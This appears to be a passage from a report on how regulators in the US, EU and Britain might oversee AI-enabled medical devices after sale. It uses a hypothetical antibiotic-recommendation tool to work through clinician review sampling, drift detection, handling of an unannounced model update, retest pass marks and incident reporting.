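On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources and triggers for reassessment among the topics. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA said that retrospective tests and static benchmarks can provide a baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions.

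The agency's 2026 discussion paper is more specific. According to Innolitics, it suggests three kinds of monitoring. Each would catch different problems in the antibiotic tool.

The maker periodically re-runs its original benchmarks and compares the results with the original pass marks. These tests can detect overnight that the model has changed, but they cannot detect a change in patients because the test cases stay the same.

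In a **sampled clinician review**, independent clinicians grade a sample of real inputs and outputs. Suppose specialists grade 50 random recommendations a week, and the maker investigates if they find three or more serious errors in four weeks. At the usual serious error rate of 0.5%, each four-week period has an 8% chance of a false alarm, or about one a year. If a fault raises the rate to 3%, the review has a 94% chance of detecting it within four weeks. In that time, the hospital will have treated about 770 patients, and the tool will have made about 23 serious errors for doctors to catch.

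**Drift detection** uses software to monitor changes in the tool's inputs and outputs. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the FDA's 2025 request covered both. If the share of records with no kidney result jumped from 4% to 15% after the laboratory changed its system, that would be worth investigating the same day. But drift doesn't show that the advice is worse. For example, the tool may recommend less nitrofurantoin because the hospital has opened a kidney unit. Drift detection would miss the spread of resistance described earlier unless the software also tracked culture results.

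The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. An agent could read all 10,000 recommendations a year, while specialists sampling 50 a week would read about 2,600. But if the agent is an LLM, it may miss the same problems the tool misses, so the maker would have to validate it like any other LLM judge and still have specialists review the random sample.

*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) proposes extra surveillance for AI devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could meaningfully harm patients, leaving other AI devices to the general rules for devices. The antibiotic tool would meet both criteria.

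### Less evidence before sale, more after

The discussion paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics has argued for this since 2024 and once suggested a split of 90% before sale and 10% after. It says a study before sale covers only one version and one group of patients, and the company must pay for it before earning anything. Innolitics is right that such a study cannot test later versions of the model. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is on sale and can catch failures that nobody predicted.

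However, monitoring finds an error after a patient has been exposed to it. If 50 hospitals bought the faulty tool in the example above and each relied on its own review, there would be about 1,150 serious errors in four weeks. If the hospitals pooled their reviews of 50 recommendations each, specialists would see about 75 serious errors in the first week instead of one or two. The trade is therefore easier to defend for a widely used product with shared data than for a small company's product with one customer.

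It also depends on how soon anyone can tell the advice was wrong. A urine culture takes a couple of days, so the antibiotic tool is a fairly good candidate. A tool that recommends cancer treatment might be on sale for years before the results were clear.

Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may also need new legal authority, a question the FDA leaves open. Under the current quality rules, a design change after release triggers new verification, but a generative AI device's performance can drift even when the maker has changed nothing. The FDA can already order surveillance studies for certain devices, including some whose failure could seriously harm patients, but that is narrower than requiring benchmarks to be re-run on every generative AI device.

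Lenz also points out that FDA guidance on De Novo requests and premarket approval already says the agency may rely on data collected after sale to authorise a device when questions about effectiveness remain. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to do so. A company should not budget for a smaller study before sale until the FDA has accepted one.

Britain may try something similar. The National Commission recommended staged authorisation, and the government has accepted all of the Commission's recommendations. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares the approach to the plates that learner drivers display. Stages would make the trade much safer because they can limit how many patients a mistake reaches. For example, the antibiotic tool could start on two wards, with a pharmacist checking every recommendation, and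 expand only if its error rate is acceptable after 600 patients. The regulator would also need to be able and willing to stop the expansion.

### A confidential file on the foundation model

The FDA is also considering a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The model's developer would give the FDA confidential information, and device makers could refer to it in their own applications with the developer's permission. Innolitics lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of patients, and commitments to announce updates.

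This could solve a problem for the maker of the antibiotic tool, which cannot submit information that the supplier refuses to share. Testing would still be needed, because a file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

Developers may choose not to file. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A large developer may earn very little from medical devices, and a device maker has little bargaining power. The promise to announce updates is probably the most useful item, because a file describing last year's model is little help in judging the one now running.

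### The supplier updates the model overnight

At 2 a.m., the supplier replaces the model behind the antibiotic tool without warning. An hour later, the maker's software runs its nightly test, which compares the drug, dose and duration the tool recommends for the same 200 patient records with the previous night's results. Usually the recommendations for about two records change because of randomness in the model. Tonight 14 change, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million nights.

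The maker should stop using the new model before finding out whether it is better. If the supplier still offers the old version, the software can switch back to it. Otherwise, the tool should stop giving advice and show doctors the hospital's guideline. At about 27 patients a day, one or two people may have received advice from the new model, and someone should check their prescriptions that night.

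In the morning, specialists review the 14 changes. Nine are harmless because the old and new treatments are equally suitable. Three replace unsuitable advice with suitable advice. The other two replace suitable advice with a dangerous dose for patients with poor kidney function. If the old model gave suitable advice in 180 of the 200 cases, the new one does so in 181.

Two new serious errors in 200 are a good reason to test the new model fully before adopting it, although they do not prove that it exceeds the 2% limit. The original plan of 313 cases with no more than two serious errors is too small for frequent updates, because a good tool with a true serious-error rate of 0.5% has a 79% chance of passing once but only a 24% chance of passing six times in a row (0.79⁶). With 600 cases and up to six serious errors allowed, the same tool would pass each test about 97% of the time, while a tool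 at the 2% limit would still pass less than 5% of the time.

Having two specialists grade all 600 answers would take about 100 hours for every update. The maker can reduce this by running the old and new versions on the same records and having specialists grade only the answers where the recommended treatment changed. If 8% changed, that would be 48 answers and about eight hours. The stated reasons still need checking, because the new version might recommend the same drug but justify it with an allergy that isn't in the patient's record. The maker must also keep the records hidden from the people who adjust the tool, and should replace some of the records each year.

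The table shows what the change plan might require. No regulator has set these pass marks, and the maker should finalize them before the first sale.

| Retest | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Serious errors | No more than six in 600 records |
| Kidney function and unit conversions | A safe dose in every test record |
| Deferral | Refers at least 95% of cases that need a specialist, and no more than 10% of the others |
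| Consistency | Acceptable advice in every repeated run for at least 95% of patients |
| Stated reasons | No invented fact that could change treatment in 300 answers |

In this example, the new model fails on kidney function. The maker could have ordinary software calculate the dose, or keep the old version until the supplier retires it. If the maker changes the tool, it has to rerun all the tests, because a fix for one kind of patient can make the advice worse for another.

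The maker should tell the hospital about the incident the same day, because the hospital's doctors were using an untested product. Who else the maker must tell depends on where it sells the tool and what happened to the patients.

| | United States | EU | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker wants to adopt the new model | Nobody in advance, if an agreed PCCP covers the change and it passes; otherwise the FDA, if the change is significant | The notified body, if the law or the contract makes the change reportable | Nobody for a Class I tool; the approved body for a significant change in a higher class |
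| The update may have seriously harmed a patient | The FDA, usually within 30 days | The national authority, within 15 days, or 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration | The MHRA, with the same deadlines as in the EU |

A PCCP would not have allowed the overnight update itself, because a plan requires the maker to test a change before it reaches patients. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is asking how makers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' models. The options it is considering range from having makers record the change in their own files to requiring authorisation before the change goes live. The most practical protection is the maker's contract with the model supplier. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, and the antibiotic tool's maker should do this before its first study.

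A machine-learning researcher would report the same update as a new leaderboard entry, with a score of 90.5% compared with 90% for the old model. The old score would remain correct for the old model, and nobody would have to explain the two cases that got worse, because no patient was relying on the earlier answers. But the maker of the clinical tool has to find out why it now recommends dangerous doses for two patients when its earlier recommendations for them were safe, even though its score went up.
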